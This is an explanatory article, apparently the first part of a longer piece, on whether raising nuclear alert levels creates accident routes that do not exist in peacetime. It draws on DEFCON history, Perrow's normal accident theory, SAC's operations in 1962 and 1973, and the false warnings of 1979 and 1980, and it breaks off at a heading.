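# Do nuclear alerts create new routes to accident? The finding, its evidence, and AI under pressure

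## What is a nuclear alert, and what is claimed about it?

A nuclear alert is a temporary rise in the readiness of a state's nuclear forces. Leaders order one when they fear an attack, or when they want a rival to see that they are serious. Some organization theorists claim that an alert makes ordinary accidents more likely and also makes possible some accidents that could not happen in peacetime. The political scientist Scott Sagan made the fullest case for this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified US archives.

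### Alert levels and the DEFCON scale

Armed forces grade their readiness in steps, from routine up to ready for immediate war, and each step is an alert level. The United States raised and lowered its forces' readiness for years before it had a single scale for doing so. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021), a notice introducing declassified records, traces US alerts from the Berlin crisis of 1948 through the Suez and Taiwan crises of the 1950s. These alerts were ostensibly meant to deter adversaries or support diplomacy. Several involved the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles until 1992.

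Before November 1959, military commands used different alert systems. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, had normal, increased and maximum readiness, and increased readiness was divided into four numbered conditions. Officers saw that in an emergency one headquarters could easily misread what another meant. In August 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, therefore approved a uniform scale of defense conditions, or DEFCONs, which took effect that November. *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* (Burr and Kimball, 2022) describes the scale as a way to raise alert levels on a coordinated basis. It was first used in May 1960, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, walked out of a summit in Paris. The US Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, moved the forces from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3 as a precaution.

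Lower DEFCON numbers mean higher readiness. The definitions below condense the Joint Chiefs' memorandum quoted in The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025).

| Level | Name in exercises | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Fade Out | Normal readiness, sustainable indefinitely, in balance with routine training and equipping |
| DEFCON 4 | Double Take | Increased intelligence watch and continuing analysis of the area of tension |
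| DEFCON 3 | Round House | Certain portions of the forces go above normal readiness |
| DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace | A further increase, short of the maximum; some deployments and civil measures may be necessary |
| DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol | Maximum readiness to carry out war plans |

Exercises have separate names so that nobody mistakes a drill for a real order, according to the online *Encyclopedia of WW3*. So the planners recognized early on that at least one kind of error could happen during an alert.

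Different commands can be at different levels at the same time. Smithsonian Magazine notes that SAC's crews spent much of the Cold War at DEFCON 4. SAC is publicly known to have gone to DEFCON 2 only once, during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and no US force is known to have reached DEFCON 1. The definitions are vague about what forces do at each level. At DEFCON 3, "certain portions" of the forces act, but how they act depends on each command's plans, so a leader who orders a change of level sets off many detailed instructions that he has probably never read.

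### The always/never problem

Political leaders expect the people who look after nuclear weapons to ensure that they always work when a valid order comes, and never go off or go missing otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. Sagan discusses it near the end of his book, in a passage that the blogger Milan transcribes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. US commanders had to be able to strike an enormous variety of Soviet targets at any hour of any day, even after absorbing a nuclear attack, while allowing no serious accident, accidental detonation or unauthorized use. Sagan thought this was an impossible assignment, and that the military had performed it better than anyone should have expected, though less well than the public believed.

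The two demands conflict because a lock or a second signature that stops an unwanted launch can also delay a wanted one. In peacetime the delay matters little, since nobody expects a launch order. In *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, Steinbruner (1986) called the prevention of unauthorized use "negative control" and the assurance that authorized orders get through "positive control". He explained that peacetime procedures put negative control first, and that if a state kept them unchanged in a grave crisis, an enemy could defeat it by killing the few people able to release the weapons. He estimated that incapacitating either superpower's command system would take between 1 and 5 percent of the arsenals existing at the time. An alert therefore shifts effort towards positive control, the "always" demand.

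Some of the shift follows written alert procedures. The rest, Steinbruner argued, happens spontaneously as scattered units respond to their own circumstances, and nobody can know the full effects beforehand. Planners therefore cannot write safeguards against all of them.

Some steps in an alert tighten control, though. The *Encyclopedia of WW3* lists tighter security at DEFCON 4, with special attention to sabotage, and a ban at both DEFCON 4 and DEFCON 3 on measures an adversary could consider provocative.

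### Complexity, coupling and the rival theory

The theory behind the claim comes from *Normal Accidents*, a book by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, first published in 1984. Perrow started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, where several small failures combined and much of the reactor core melted. The book opens with an everyday example, summarized in Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, of a person trying to get to a job interview. The coffee pot cracks, and the person, now running late, locks the car keys inside. The spare key is out on loan, the neighbour's car has a dead generator, and the buses are on strike. The person misses the interview even though each failure was trivial and had a backup.

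Both of Perrow's variables appear in the story. *Interactive complexity* means that parts of a system can affect each other in ways its designers and operators did not foresee, as the coffee pot and the loaned key do. *Tight coupling* means that one part acts on another so fast or so directly that there is little time or slack to stop an error. The coupling is tight here because the interview has a fixed time. If it could have taken place at any time that week, the same failures would only have caused an annoying morning.

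A system must be both complex and tightly coupled to be prone to what Perrow called a normal accident. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives a dam as an example of tight coupling without much complexity, because a failure there spreads but everyone can understand it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a department can find another teacher or retract a bad decision. Perrow's chart of industries and institutions puts nuclear weapons accidents and military early warning where both properties are high. He held that such systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, even if they are rare.

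Systems can move on Perrow's chart, as air traffic control did when separation rules and narrow routes made it less tightly coupled. By the same reasoning, an alert should move a nuclear force the other way within hours, because it shortens the time available for checks and brings normally separate units into contact. An alert is also a precaution against surprise attack, and Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that safety measures add complexity of their own and so may help create new categories of accident. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown.

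The rival to Perrow's theory is high reliability theory. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) treat the two as the prominent sociological schools on how organizations cause or prevent accidents. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began the research at Berkeley in the mid-1980s. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, where disaster seemed likely but was rare, and they credited good organization. The post *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the elements of such organization, including redundant channels, authority for the people closest to a problem, continuous training, a strong safety culture and a habit of learning from near misses. If that is right, a force that rehearses its alerts thoroughly enough should be able to run them safely. Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear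 record and preferred Perrow's, but his conclusion is still disputed.

### How the idea developed

The argument about alerts developed over about ten years. Paul Bracken, a former defence analyst, published *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* in 1983. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Bracken thought the greatest change in nuclear forces over the previous twenty years was a shift from loose to tight coupling between warning and response. A burst of radio traffic between Soviet command centres and missile fields would now reach the systems that governed American forces almost at once. Each side's precautions could then set off the other's, which Bracken called a mutually reinforcing alert. His precedent was 1914, when the European powers had tied their mobilization plans to railway timetables and found that they could not mobilize only partially. The reviewer notes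 that those plans took two or three days to unfold, whereas the same process in the 1980s might take perhaps twenty minutes.

Bracken had described one dangerous system. A year later, Perrow gave a general reason why good management might not be enough to make such a system safe. Sagan's 1985 article "Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management", in the journal *International Security*, then focused on alerts themselves and how political leaders handle them.

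Bruce Blair was on duty in a missile launch bunker during the alert of October 1973. In *Loose Cannons* (2020), he recalls the crew waiting for an order to fire. Hundreds of hours in simulators had taught them to regard such an order as inexorable. His first book on the subject, *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), was about the vulnerability of the command system. He added much of the Soviet side in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), drawing on conversations with Russian experts, including former launch officers.

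Sagan's book of the same year provided the archival evidence and also changed the theory. By Perrow's account, Sagan gave new weight to the narrow limits of people's reasoning in risky organizations and to the interests of groups inside them, which made training ineffective and kept people from learning lessons. Perrow's theory had been mostly about structure, and Sagan added that people have reasons not to report what went wrong.

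### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

"Nuclear accident" can mean several things, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

In an accident with a weapon, a bomb may burn in a crash, sink in the sea or, at worst, detonate, although nobody meant to use it. The main protections are the design of the weapon and the rules for handling it. Unauthorized use means that someone with physical control of a weapon fires it without a valid order. Locks, codes and the rule that nobody acts alone protect against this. War can also begin through error, even with working weapons and obedient officers, if a leader gives a valid order because of a false warning, or if two governments each read the other's defensive steps as preparations to strike. The protections against this are mainly time and information from more than one source. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) similarly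 divides missile launches into mistaken, accidental and unauthorized ones.

An alert can affect these outcomes to different degrees. The loss of a bomb from an aircraft on alert is not evidence that war was close, and a false warning is not evidence of how a warhead behaves in a fire. But during a crisis one outcome can lead to another. Officers who expect an attack may mistake an accidental explosion at a bomber base for the start of one. Leitenberg (1995), in an outline of nuclear dangers since 1945, lists weapon accidents and failures of warning separately, then adds an entry for both in a crisis. He calls this entry "cascading accidents" and credits Sagan and Blair.

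### The claim in a form that evidence can refute

For rare events, the daily chance of a given kind of accident is roughly the sum of the chances of the separate sequences that lead to it, $p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$. The weak version of the claim is that an alert increases some of these terms, because crews fly more, sleep less and handle more weapons. The strong version is that an alert also makes new sequences possible, adding terms $p_{n+1}, p_{n+2}, \dots$ that were zero before.

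Years of safe peacetime operation are good evidence about the accident pathways that already exist in peacetime. If only the weak version is true, a commander can scale up from that record and add some caution. If the strong version is true, this is not enough, because the record gives no evidence about sequences of events that could not happen in peacetime. The new pathways may still be very unlikely. An alert may also reduce the risk from some of the old ones, for instance by putting more guards around a weapon store, so the strong version could be true of an alert that left the total risk of some accidents about the same.

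A case supports the strong version if at least one necessary step in the sequence was possible only because someone had raised the alert level. Such a sequence is an *alert-generated pathway*. If every step was possible without the alert, the case supports the weak version at most.

For example, in December 1959, in the first months of the DEFCON system, the Joint Chiefs allowed three types of fighter in Alaska to fly with nuclear air-to-air rockets under conditions of increased readiness. Fighters crash in peacetime too, but an alert made it possible for a crash to leave a nuclear warhead in the wreckage, provided that no peacetime rule also let nuclear-armed fighters fly there. By contrast, if a warhead had slipped from a trolley during an alert, in a depot where crews moved warheads every week, haste might have made the slip more likely, but the same accident could have happened without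 the alert.

The removal test takes away the alert but keeps the crisis, because otherwise every frightened misjudgement of the period would be attributed to the alert. The test also needs the right level of description. "An aircraft crashed" is so general that it could happen on any day, and "this aircraft crashed on this runway on this night" is so specific that it could happen only once, so either one settles the answer in advance. The useful level is the kind of step involved, such as putting a weapon where it would not be under peacetime rules, or suspending a check that people normally perform.

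The baseline is the force's level of readiness before the alert, and SAC's forces were seldom at rest even then. An accident that grew out of SAC's everyday readiness at DEFCON 4 is evidence about the dangers of keeping weapons ready at all. Only the steps that came with the move to DEFCON 3 or 2 are part of the alert.

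## What does a nuclear force do when its alert level rises?

SAC kept a large part of its force ready for war even at DEFCON 4. General Thomas Power, its commander, started ground alert in October 1957. Bombers stood near the runway with their weapons loaded and crews close by, ready to take off within 15 minutes. By July 1961 half of the bombers and tankers were on ground alert, according to *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), a history by the command's own historians. A few more bombers were always in the air. So when the DEFCON changed, most of the new work fell on the other half of the force: aircraft under repair, crews on leave, and missiles that contractors had not yet handed over.

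A secret checklist from September 1964 is the most detailed public account of that work. It belonged to a wing at Forbes Air Force Base in Kansas that flew reconnaissance jets and kept nine Atlas intercontinental missiles. The National Security Archive published it with an introduction, *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War*, which sets out SAC's actions at each alert level.

### Bombers

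At DEFCON 3, the battle staff assembled at each SAC base, tightened security and prepared plans to move aircraft elsewhere. Aircraft could fly no further than four hours from home. DEFCON 2 required the "immediate generation of the SAC force". To *generate* a bomber or missile was to arm it and make it ready to launch, whatever state it was in. Everyone came back from leave, crews for the first wave of an attack had to stay on base, and nearly all ordinary flying stopped so that mechanics could prepare the aircraft. During the Cuban crisis, mechanics made bombers that were in maintenance just airworthy enough for a war mission, a lower standard than peacetime flights required.

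Crews remember the alert of October 1973, at DEFCON 3, as long hours of preparation. Smithsonian magazine tells of Steve Winkle, a navigator on Guam, whose crew prepared two B-52s for others and then stood alert on a third. Ed MacNeil, a pilot in New Hampshire, and his navigator received the folders that held their route and targets at seven in the morning. The two-person rule stayed fully in force, so nobody could hold a folder without a second officer present. Because they were a crew of only two, neither man could sleep or go to the bathroom alone until guards took over the bomber that evening. They had slept less than two hours in the previous 36. If the crisis had worsened, they might have had to fly to another base in poor weather, in an aircraft heavier than any MacNeil had flown.

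The flight to another base would have been part of a dispersal. Spreading bombers over more airfields gives an enemy more targets to hit and lets more aircraft take off in a given time. SAC's plans used civilian airfields as well as military ones. History in Pieces, a film archive site, has footage of B-47 bombers parked at Memphis Airport in October 1962. Since SAC armed all of its bombers during that crisis, dispersal moved nuclear weapons off the bases that normally held them.

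Airborne alert protects bombers by keeping some of them in the air. In 1962 each B-52 on these flights usually carried either four hydrogen bombs or two larger ones. The main safeguard was a procedure SAC called "positive control". A bomber flew to a checkpoint and circled there until it received a separate message to attack, and without that message it could not go on to its target. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, date the procedure to 1954-1960. Despite its name, it was a form of what Steinbruner called negative control. A higher alert level did not change the procedure, but it put more bombs in the air, and a crash could scatter or burn them.

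### Missiles

For missile crews, DEFCON 3 meant a 24-hour work schedule. Technicians returned missiles to service that had been off alert or in the middle of maintenance. In a launch bunker in Montana, Blair and his fellow officer learned of the 1973 alert from a coded message over a loudspeaker. They confirmed it with the other bunkers in their squadron and checked that the blast doors were shut. Then each man took a launch key and a card for authenticating orders from his safe and laid them on the console. The keys and cards stayed there throughout the two-day alert, including during shift changes. Blair told Smithsonian magazine that this saved a little time, avoided the risk of an officer forgetting his padlock combination, and put the crew in the right frame of mind. The locked safes no longer secured the keys and cards, but a launch still needed two officers and a valid order.

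At DEFCON 2, launch crews also stopped all non-essential communications and kept everyone else out of the control sites. SAC could take over new missiles that Air Force Systems Command was testing at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California and Cape Canaveral in Florida. Under a standing agreement, Systems Command would hand over any that could carry a warhead and be launched.

*The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris, 2012) recounts that SAC first used this agreement on 24 October 1962. The day before, SAC crews had replaced the test staff and contractors at Vandenberg's Minuteman launchers. The crews entered targets into the guidance systems and exchanged test nose cones for nuclear warheads. By 30 October, nine of the base's twenty launchers held armed missiles. Five of these missiles were Minutemen, and two of the five soon came off alert because their guidance sections needed maintenance.

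The first operational Minuteman missiles, at Malmstrom in Montana, went on alert on 27 October, before the base was finished as a missile site. Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that contractors had to remain there to keep the missiles ready. SAC would normally have waited for the testing command to finish its work and transfer the missiles, but the alert removed that waiting period.

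### Interceptors and submarines

The air defence of North America relied partly on fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air weapons to destroy incoming Soviet bombers. These interceptors, like bombers, were easy targets when many shared a base, so in October 1962 they flew to other airfields. They carried their nuclear weapons with them so that they could fight from the new bases without waiting for transport aircraft. Some of the fighters, such as the F-106, had a single seat, so in flight there was no second person to enforce the rule that no one should be alone with a nuclear weapon.

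Missile submarines are easy to hit in port but hard to find at sea, so an alert sends them out. According to Norris, three Polaris submarines with 48 missiles were normally on alert, and this rose to seven with 112 missiles after the move to DEFCON 3. The commander of one of these submarines counted only five within range of the Soviet Union. He also recalled that two submarines were at Holy Loch in Scotland when the order came, having their pumps, motors, electronics and weapons worked on. Both were at sea within 24 hours, so the alert cut short their routine repairs and loading.

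In the Pacific, older submarines carried Regulus cruise missiles, which they had to surface to fire. The crew of one, the *Grayback*, pre-armed its warheads when it reached its patrol area. The crew then had to throw one more switch to make the warheads ready for launch.

### Command posts and the authority to launch

When the alert level rises, staff fill the command posts, and extra airborne posts take off in case those on the ground are destroyed. Commands also send a great many messages. SAC divided its messages into "Blue Dot" messages, which dealt with preparation, such as a change of DEFCON or a dispersal, and "Red Dot" messages, which dealt with launching and carrying out attacks. When a B-52 crew heard the klaxon, they started the engines while decoding the message, and often didn't know which kind it was until they had decoded it. If it was only preparatory, they shut the engines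 down and waited in the aircraft.

Red Dot 1 sent the bombers on daily alert to their checkpoints. Red Dot 4 ordered the attack and the launch of the missiles, which had no checkpoint to wait at. The codes and the separation between launching bombers and ordering them to attack stayed in place at every alert level. At DEFCON 1, bomber crews would have stayed in their aircraft, and SAC could have ordered missile crews to count down to the last point where they could still hold.

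Orders normally go from the President to the Secretary of Defense, and then through the Joint Chiefs to the commanders who carry them out, according to the emergency procedures of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979). *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, published by the State Department, describes an exception for when an attack had cut communications. The President authorized certain commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency when circumstances did not allow a specific decision from him or his successor. The authority lasted only until they could reach one of them. Each commander had to make sure that nobody assumed this authority through "accident or misinformation". The government still withholds several paragraphs, so the exact limits remain unknown.

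Under these terms, authority transferred after an attack and a loss of contact, not merely because the DEFCON was raised. But the checklist included a Blue Dot message for a change in the position of SAC's commander under these arrangements, so crews had to be ready to recognize one. With the whole force generated, a commander who wrongly believed that Washington had been destroyed would have had about twice as many weapons ready to use.

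The table lists the steps with the safeguards that each one affects.

| Step | Purpose | Safeguard suspended or shortened | Safeguard unchanged or tightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall crews and keep them on base | A crew for every aircraft | Rest between duties | Tighter base security |
| Generate and load the remaining bombers | More weapons ready for take-off | Full repairs before flight | Two-person custody of weapons and war orders |
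| Disperse bombers | More targets for an attacker, faster take-off | Storage inside a SAC base | Need for a valid order to attack |
| Expand airborne alert | Bombers that survive an attack on their bases | Storage of weapons on the ground | Wait at the checkpoint for a second message |
| Return missiles to alert | More missiles ready | Time for maintenance | Two officers and a valid order for launch |
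| Take out keys and code cards | A faster response to orders | Locked safes | Two officers, closed blast doors |
| Arm test and unfinished missiles | Extra missiles at short notice | Completion of testing and normal handover | Need for a valid launch order |
| Disperse armed interceptors | Survival of the air defences | Peacetime limits on flights with nuclear weapons, and a second person in single-seat fighters | Safety features built into the warheads |
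| Send submarines to sea | Protection from attack in port | Time for repairs and loading | Need for a valid launch order |
| Staff command posts and launch airborne ones | Control of the force after an attack | Time to consider each message | Codes and authentication |
| Prepare for delegated authority | Retaliation if nobody can reach the President | None until an attack cuts communications, then the President's specific decision | Normal chain of command until then |

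Several of these steps only extended what SAC did every day. Taking over the test missiles and dispersing interceptors with nuclear weapons aboard were much further from routine and are the steps most likely to pass the removal test.

### SAC's move to DEFCON 2 in October 1962

President Kennedy announced the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba on television at 7 p.m. Washington time on Monday 22 October, and US forces worldwide went to DEFCON 3 at that moment. SAC's battle staffs were already working around the clock, and its larger airborne alert had started two hours earlier. Norris dates SAC's move to DEFCON 2 to 10 a.m. on 24 October, as the naval quarantine of Cuba took effect. Burr, less precisely, puts it within hours of the speech. The decision appears in a memorandum by Curtis LeMay, then Air Force chief of staff, in the National Security Archive's (2020) collection on US nuclear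 posture. An hour after the change, Power addressed his whole force on the seriousness of the situation. On his own initiative, he spoke without code so that the Soviets would hear.

The figures below for 19 October and 4 November come from Norris, and those for 24 October come from Burr. Both used SAC's formerly secret history of the crisis.

| Ready for use | 19 October | 24 October | 4 November |
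|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 653 | 1,436 | 1,479 |
| Missiles | 112 | 145 | 182 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1,422 | about 2,900 | 2,952 |
| Tankers | 358 | not given | 1,003 |

The number of ready weapons doubled in a little over two weeks. (Norris also gives the peak as 2,962, a negligible difference.) Of the 826 bombers that SAC added, 783, or about 95 percent, were ready by 24 October, the day SAC reached DEFCON 2 according to Norris. If both dates are right, much of the loading happened under DEFCON 3 or even before it, so the official alert level is a poor guide to when the risky work took place.

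The missiles took longer to prepare, and fewer than half of the additional 70 were ready by 24 October. The number ready also changed from day to day, and even from hour to hour, depending on repairs and the supply of liquid oxygen, which the Atlas and Titan missiles burned with their fuel. While SAC was at DEFCON 2, it could launch 92.5 percent of its bombers and missiles within an hour.

The B-47 bombers dispersed even faster. The first left its base within two hours of the order, and within 24 hours 183 had moved from 15 bases to 32 other locations.

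The airborne alert normally launched 12 B-52s a day. During the crisis this rose to 66 a day and later to 75. Burr gives the number in the air at any moment as 65, and SAC's flying hours provide a check on that figure. From 22 October to 21 November, SAC launched 2,088 B-52s on airborne alert, and they flew for 47,168 hours, or about 22.6 hours each. The operation lasted about 705 hours, so the average number in the air was

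$$\frac{47{,}168}{705} \approx 67.$$

With flights of the same length, the normal 12 launches a day would have kept about 11 bombers in the air, so the alert multiplied the number of airborne nuclear bombers by about six. Between 23 October and 26 November, SAC's bombers made 2,511 flights with 8,101 weapons aboard, counting a weapon each time it flew. Norris reports no accidents on these flights.

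SAC reached its greatest strength on 4 November, a week after Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. It stayed at DEFCON 2 until 21 November and returned to DEFCON 4 on the 27th.

### What a modern force still has to do

Much of the work done in 1962 is no longer necessary. Minuteman missiles use solid fuel, so crews do not have to load liquid oxygen before a launch, and SAC could keep more than 90 percent of them on alert in ordinary times. When SAC took its last bombers off daily alert in September 1991, it left 500 missiles on alert. An alert therefore no longer requires a rush to finish missile maintenance or borrow from a test range. Submarines on patrol are also ready, but those in port still have to finish their repairs and leave. US interceptors no longer carry nuclear weapons.

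Raising the alert level still means recalling people, tightening security, staffing command posts and handling extra messages, and a single order still triggers these steps together. On 11 September 2001, according to Blair, officials ordered DEFCON 3 because it was the quickest way to secure the perimeters of military bases, though they knew it was poorly suited to dealing with terrorists in hijacked airliners. The same order closed the blast doors at NORAD's mountain headquarters in Colorado and put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert.

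Raising the alert level now involves a larger change for bombers in one respect. After 1991, SAC expected to need up to 24 hours to make them ready, because they no longer stood loaded beside the runway. In 1962, SAC bases routinely kept B-52s loaded with hydrogen bombs, and a loading accident could have happened in any week of the year. With the bombers off daily alert, a rise in the alert level would require crews to take the weapons out of storage and load them.

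## How do those steps create accident routes that peacetime lacks?

Crews practise most of the steps in an alert separately, and each step has its own checks, but theorists worry about many steps happening together. Bracken states this worry most fully in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, an essay he wrote after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. He agreed with military officials that a flock of geese on a radar screen, or a broken computer chip, would not start a war. Engineers had added checks after each scare, and he thought war from a single failure had become much less likely than it was twenty-five years earlier. But several errors close together can combine in far more ways than any designer can prepare for. An alert makes such combinations more likely by increasing military activity, and it removes some of the checks that would have contained them.

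The record of false warnings supports him on single errors. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported to the US Senate, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, that duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about warning-sensor readings in 1979 and the first half of 1980. They held another 147 about detections that might have meant a threat to North America. Only four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers, and none reached the stage that would have included the President. (Bracken puts the false alarms of 1979 to 1982 at about 1,500, so he must have counted more narrowly.) But all these incidents happened in peacetime.

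### Tighter coupling between warnings and weapons

A force that expects an attack tries to respond to warnings faster, so officers decide beforehand which actions each kind of warning will trigger. If a warning is false, the force begins to act before anyone has checked it, and the first action can trigger others.

Two false alarms showed that US forces were already coupled in this way at ordinary readiness. On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation got into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion and notes that NORAD could not reproduce the exact fault. Ten fighters took off from three bases in the United States and Canada, and the President's emergency command aircraft took off without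 him. Robert Gates, then on the White House staff, later recounted that national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip turned some zeros into twos. At 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. But SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, so the crews of about a hundred B-52s went to their aircraft and started the engines.

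Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. The duty officer at the Pentagon then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The routine for such a conference included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off. That aircraft took off from Hawaii after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The National Security Archive describes the reasons for the launch as mysterious, but Hart and Goldwater attribute it to the conference routine, which was still running, and their explanation seems sufficient.

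Neither alarm came during a raised alert, so neither passes the removal test. They show only how far one false signal could travel through a force at everyday readiness. At DEFCON 2, twice as many bombers would have been ready to respond to the same signal.

Even without an alert, officials had little time to judge a warning. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the west coast registered an old rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) records that he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

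### Checks that commanders remove on purpose

Bracken writes that the removal of checks and balances is "what it means to go on alert". An error that a suspended check would have caught reaches the next check, where the people on duty are also in a hurry.

After the false alarms of June 1980, SAC made the opposite trade. Its new rule required the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the data coming directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The comparison makes a false start less likely but uses up some of the few minutes in which bombers could escape a real attack. As the alert level rises, those minutes matter more, and the case for skipping the comparison gets stronger.

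A toy example with invented numbers shows how quickly protection can disappear. Suppose that an error must get past four independent safeguards, each of which fails 1 time in 100. The chance that it gets past all four is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^4=\frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}.$$

An alert then removes one safeguard, and haste makes each of the other three fail 1 time in 20. The chance becomes

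$$\left(\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^3=\frac{1}{8{,}000},$$

which is 12,500 times greater. The missing safeguard accounts for a factor of 100 and haste for a factor of 125. A commander who kept all four checks but hurried everyone to the same degree would still face a chance of 1 in 160,000, or 625 times the peacetime figure.

Suspending a check creates a new route to accident only if the check had stopped every error in peacetime. If it sometimes failed, a few errors were already getting through, and suspending it makes an accident that was already possible more frequent.

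The multiplication also depends on the safeguards failing independently, which they may not do. Suppose a single cause, such as a communications breakdown, disables all four at once 1 time in 1,000. The error then gets through about that often, instead of 1 time in 100 million. Testing the safeguards one by one would not reveal the problem, because each may still fail only 1 time in 100 overall.

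In November 1979, this kind of shared cause made the alarm more convincing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that the false attack did not look like a local glitch, because it appeared at NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's alternate command centre. But all four displays showed the output of one faulty system, so together they were no better evidence of an attack than one display alone. Data directly from the sensors provided a better check. In June 1980, warning satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to each command post as well as through NORAD, and the direct lines showed no missiles.

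A crisis can itself be the shared cause. In 1981 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined the military's worldwide command computers. The Press' *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'* (1981) quotes the GAO's finding that the network failed in crises because traffic peaked then. The newspaper noted that the GAO gave few details. If the finding is right, peacetime tests overstated how reliable the network would be in a crisis, when commanders would need it most.

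### Arrangements that nobody has tested together

No plan covers everything an alert requires, so people improvise with the equipment and authority they have. Each improvisation may be sensible, but no one has tested it alongside the others, so conflicts between them may appear only during the alert. In October 1962, for example, a crew at Vandenberg launched a missile in a scheduled test while other crews on the base were arming missiles for war.

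Engineers can improvise too. After the alarm of 3 June 1980, NORAD tried to find the fault by running its live warning system in the same configuration as before. On 6 June the fault came back, SAC's display again showed an attack, and bomber crews again started their engines. Programmers had meanwhile installed a modification to recognize a repeat of the error, but it did not immediately do so, according to the Department of Defense's memorandum to President Carter, *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD had nowhere else to run such tests until an off-site facility began work that September. In testimony, the GAO (1985) blamed the false warnings on a faulty chip and lax test procedures. Nobody had raised the alert level before either event, but under alert conditions there would be more repairs of this kind and less time to think about each.

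Careful tests of each part would not solve the problem. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, the engineer Nancy Leveson (2019) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose landing legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew about the signal and regarded it as normal. But the software was written to treat such a signal as a landing, so it shut down the engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both met their specifications, and the fault was in how they interacted.

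Leveson lists the conditions under which engineers may study parts separately and then combine the results. The parts must operate independently and behave the same way alone as they do together. They must have no feedback loops, and engineers must be able to examine their interactions two at a time. An alert strains all of these conditions at once. In *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, Toton and Scouras (2019) conclude that nobody can rule out in advance a failure of the whole nuclear system in which no component fails. They don't estimate how likely such a failure is. Leveson also credits the conservative engineering of nuclear command systems with keeping any of their false alarms from leading to a loss.

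### Units that normally have no contact

When bombers disperse to airfields that interceptors also use, or when a test range becomes a missile base, people start working next to units whose habits they don't know. One unit's ordinary action may block a runway or radio channel that another needs, or may look hostile. The units have no procedures for dealing with each other because they didn't need them in peacetime.

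A group of $n$ units has $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, which is 45 for 10 units and 435 for 30. An alert can create new pairs without adding units. If 30 units normally work in three separate groups of ten, there are 135 pairs within the groups. If the alert mixes the groups, there are 435, and nobody has peacetime experience with the extra 300. Most of those pairs will never interact, so the count measures how much there is to check, not how dangerous the alert is. It also leaves out accidents that need three units to interact, and 30 units can form 4,060 groups of three.

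Reports can also meet at a headquarters although the units that sent them never do. Bracken's example is the night of 5 November 1956, when Britain and France were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal and Soviet troops were putting down a revolt in Hungary. Moscow had just suggested to Washington that the two countries take joint military action at Suez. Four reports then arrived:

- Unidentified jets were flying over Turkey, and the Turkish air force had gone on alert. The "jets" were swans.
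- A hundred Soviet fighters were over Syria. In fact a much smaller escort was bringing the Syrian president home from Moscow.
- Someone had shot down a British bomber over Syria. It had come down with a mechanical fault.
- A Soviet fleet was moving through the Dardanelles. It was on a long-scheduled exercise.

General Andrew Goodpaster, at the White House, reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Each report had an innocent explanation, but because they came at the same time, they seemed related and looked like the start of a war. Bracken argues that wider sensor coverage makes such coincidences more common. Most of this episode arose from the crisis and would survive the removal test. Only the Turkish alert resulted from raised readiness, and nothing in Bracken's account suggests that it was decisive.

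### The adversary's response

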